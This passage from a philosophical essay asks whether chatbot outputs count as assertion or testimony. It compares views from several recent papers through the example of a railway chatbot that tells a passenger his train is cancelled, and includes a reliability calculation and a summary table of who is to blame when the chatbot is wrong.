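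Williams and Bayne think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths. A chatbot can defend, explain and withdraw a statement much better than a toddler can. There is also some evidence that models have states resembling beliefs. In a 2024 study that Williams and Bayne discuss, Marks and Tegmark found patterns in two models' internal activity that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity in one direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made them treat true statements as false.

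The category of proto-asserter would be nearly worthless if it included the self-calibrating thermometer, as it might seem to. Williams and Bayne answer that the thermometer cannot explain or defend its readings and does not switch between stating, joking and telling stories. They add that if engineers gave it all these abilities, it would no longer seem so obvious that it was not even a proto-asserter.

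Green and Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, since asserting and betting do not come in degrees. But Williams and Bayne are mainly discussing a capacity, and people can acquire the capacity to bet gradually even if no bet is ever partly made. More seriously, Williams and Bayne leave open what hearers may do with a proto-assertion. Parents don't blame a toddler for confusing two animals, and they wouldn't run for a bus on her word alone, as Ned is about to do on Robin's.

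### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can assert anything. They rely on Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means committing oneself to it and taking responsibility for justifying it to others. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't think to pick up a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the sentence commits a speaker to.

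Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady explain this by saying that machines lack the expressive faces and bodies that let us tell remorse from irritation, but their argument about testimony depends only on the widely shared conclusion. They argue that a machine that cannot be responsible for its statements cannot testify, so its outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for them. They call this the testimony gap and think people overlook it because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it.

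The best reply to Sparrow and Flenady starts from their concession that people may draw inferences from a machine's outputs, on their own responsibility. They accept the same kind of inference in Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. The parrot asserts nothing, but someone who knows how reliable it is can infer that something red is nearby.

Ned can do this with Robin. Suppose that the railway cancels one in ten of the trains that passengers ask about. When there is a cancellation, Robin reports it 98% of the time, and when there isn't, Robin wrongly reports one 1% of the time. If Ned knows this, then after reading the message his confidence that the train is cancelled should be:

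(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

If Robin wrongly reported cancellations 5% of the time, the figure would be only 69%. Ned therefore needs to know something about Robin's record, but the calculation does not require anybody to have intended or vouched for anything. Once he concludes that the train is cancelled, he can reason from this as freely as if Mara had told him.

Sparrow and Flenady can answer, probably correctly, that few passengers have studied Robin's record and that most trust Robin because they trust the railway. They also point out that if somebody challenges Ned, "the machine said so" excuses him but does not justify what he says. But a good record would justify it, and they themselves say that someone who has observed a machine for long enough may vouch for it without knowing how it works. They have found that nobody has to answer for the machine's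 statement, but the statement can still be good evidence.

### Closing the tab

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to respect. He uses "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge as people do at their best, by giving their word. Assertion in this sense requires the ability to cooperate, and a cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of what her partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Anyone who benefits from such respect in a joint activity owes it in return.

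Almotahari then asks whether we owe chatbots discursive respect. You would owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walked away in the middle of her sentence, but you would owe a chatbot nothing if you closed the browser tab while it was replying. He concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect for us, since otherwise we would have to return it, and that they therefore cannot cooperate in the relevant sense and cannot assert anything.

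The closed-tab example shows that we cannot wrong a chatbot by leaving, but it does not clearly show what the chatbot is disposed to do. Robin might reliably work out what Ned wants and shape its answers to suit him, and Ned might still owe Robin nothing because leaving does it no harm. Almotahari allows that an adult who speaks respectfully to a small child has no claim to the same treatment in return. He explains this by the difference in their abilities, which would not excuse Ned, but the case still shows that one speaker can respect another without being owed respect. A speaker that nothing can harm might be a second exception. Almotahari could insist that anything without a claim on us does not really respect us. Vulnerability would then be part of his definition of respect, but it has no obvious bearing on whether Ned can rely on what Robin writes about trains. Almotahari also allows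 that models may pass on knowledge in another way, as reliable clocks do, or monkeys that signal to one another.

A forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, stresses the thinking behind a text. This matters a great deal for some texts. Someone who receives a letter of condolence wants to know that a friend has thought about her loss, and she could not learn this from the same words produced by a chatbot. A reader of an argument may likewise want to question the person who thought it through. The reply is that people also read for other reasons. Ned wants to know whether his train is running, and he can learn this from a departure board even though nobody has thought about today's entry.

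### Trains and feelings

Petruzella (2025) argues in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people already treat chatbots as informants, but not consistently. Edward Craig drew the distinction between informants and mere sources of information. People check whether a thermometer, which is a mere source, is accurate, but they don't argue with it. They do argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and become annoyed when they are evasive. Yet if a chatbot writes that it finds a problem interesting, most people dismiss this at once as a product of its training.

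Petruzella points out that training also produces what a chatbot writes about the Battle of Hastings, so if training were enough to discredit what it says about its feelings, it would discredit its history too. People also tend to believe a chatbot that denies having feelings and explain away one that claims to have them, although training could produce either reply. Even a sincere denial does not prove that there is nothing to report, since people with depersonalisation disorder may say that they feel like automatons while still having experiences. Petruzella claims only that these habits would keep us from finding out if chatbots had feelings, not that they have them.

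The strongest objection is that a chatbot's statements about history and about its own feelings have different origins. What it writes about Hastings goes back, through its training text, to historians who examined evidence. The training text about feelings describes human feelings, so it gives the chatbot the vocabulary but no information about itself. Petruzella replies that human reports of pain have no such chain of evidence either. He adds that we trust chatbots about history because we can check what they write, not because anyone has traced where it came from.

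That second reply gives the objector a better argument. Passengers can check what Robin writes about trains, so it can build up a record on that subject, but nobody has a comparable record of its statements about its feelings. Trusting Robin only about trains is consistent, just as it is consistent to trust a barometer about air pressure but not about the time. Arguing with a chatbot doesn't show that someone regards it as an informant, either, since typing "That can't be right" often produces a better answer. Petruzella's point about denials still holds. If Robin's record gives Ned no reason to believe "I enjoy helping passengers", it also gives him no reason to believe "I have no feelings".

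### Ned and the 9:15

Suppose Ned consults Robin on two mornings. On Monday the control room cancels the 9:15, Robin tells him so, and he catches the bus. On Tuesday the control room reports only a short delay, but the sampler happens to pick "cancelled". Ned leaves the station and misses his train.

The table assumes that Robin has a good record and that the railway takes responsibility for what it writes. None of these philosophers discusses Ned, so the verdicts are inferences from their views.

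| Account | What Robin's message is | How Ned can know on Monday | Whom he can blame on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | A description, but not Robin's assertion | From Robin's record | The railway, if it used Robin to make assertions of its own |
| Green and Michel | An assertion on the railway's behalf if Robin has objectives, otherwise a signal | By relying on the railway, or on a reliable signal | The railway |
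| Nickel | Proxy speech | From a machine that responds to the facts | Whoever the law or custom makes responsible, probably the railway |
| Freiman | AI-testimony | By AI-testimony, if the definition adds reliability | The people and organisations behind Robin, in shares that Freiman leaves open |
| Mallory | A prop in a game of make-believe | As he would from a calculator | Robin only within the game; outside it, perhaps the people who run the system |
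| Williams and Bayne | A proto-assertion | From a source that is often right and responds to correction | Not Robin in the full sense, though he can correct it |
| Sparrow and Flenady | Something like the parrot's squawk, until somebody vouches for it | By his own inference, or on the word of whoever vouched | Whoever vouched, or himself if nobody did |
| Almotahari | Something like a reliable signal | As he would from a clock | Not Robin, which never gave its word |

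On any of these accounts, Ned can know on Monday that his train is cancelled, although they explain his knowledge differently. The accounts differ more about Tuesday. Where the railway is to blame, it is for putting an unreliable system on its website, or for failing to honour what the system told passengers. The railway can apologise to Ned and refund his fare.

If Mara had misinformed him, Ned could also have gone back to her window and said, "You told me it was cancelled." *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes a personal gap of this kind, which concerns what a speaker owes the person she is talking to. The paper distinguishes this gap from the one other philosophers claim to fill by holding a chatbot's owners responsible. The railway's manager can accept Ned's complaint, but she did not tell him anything about the 9:15.
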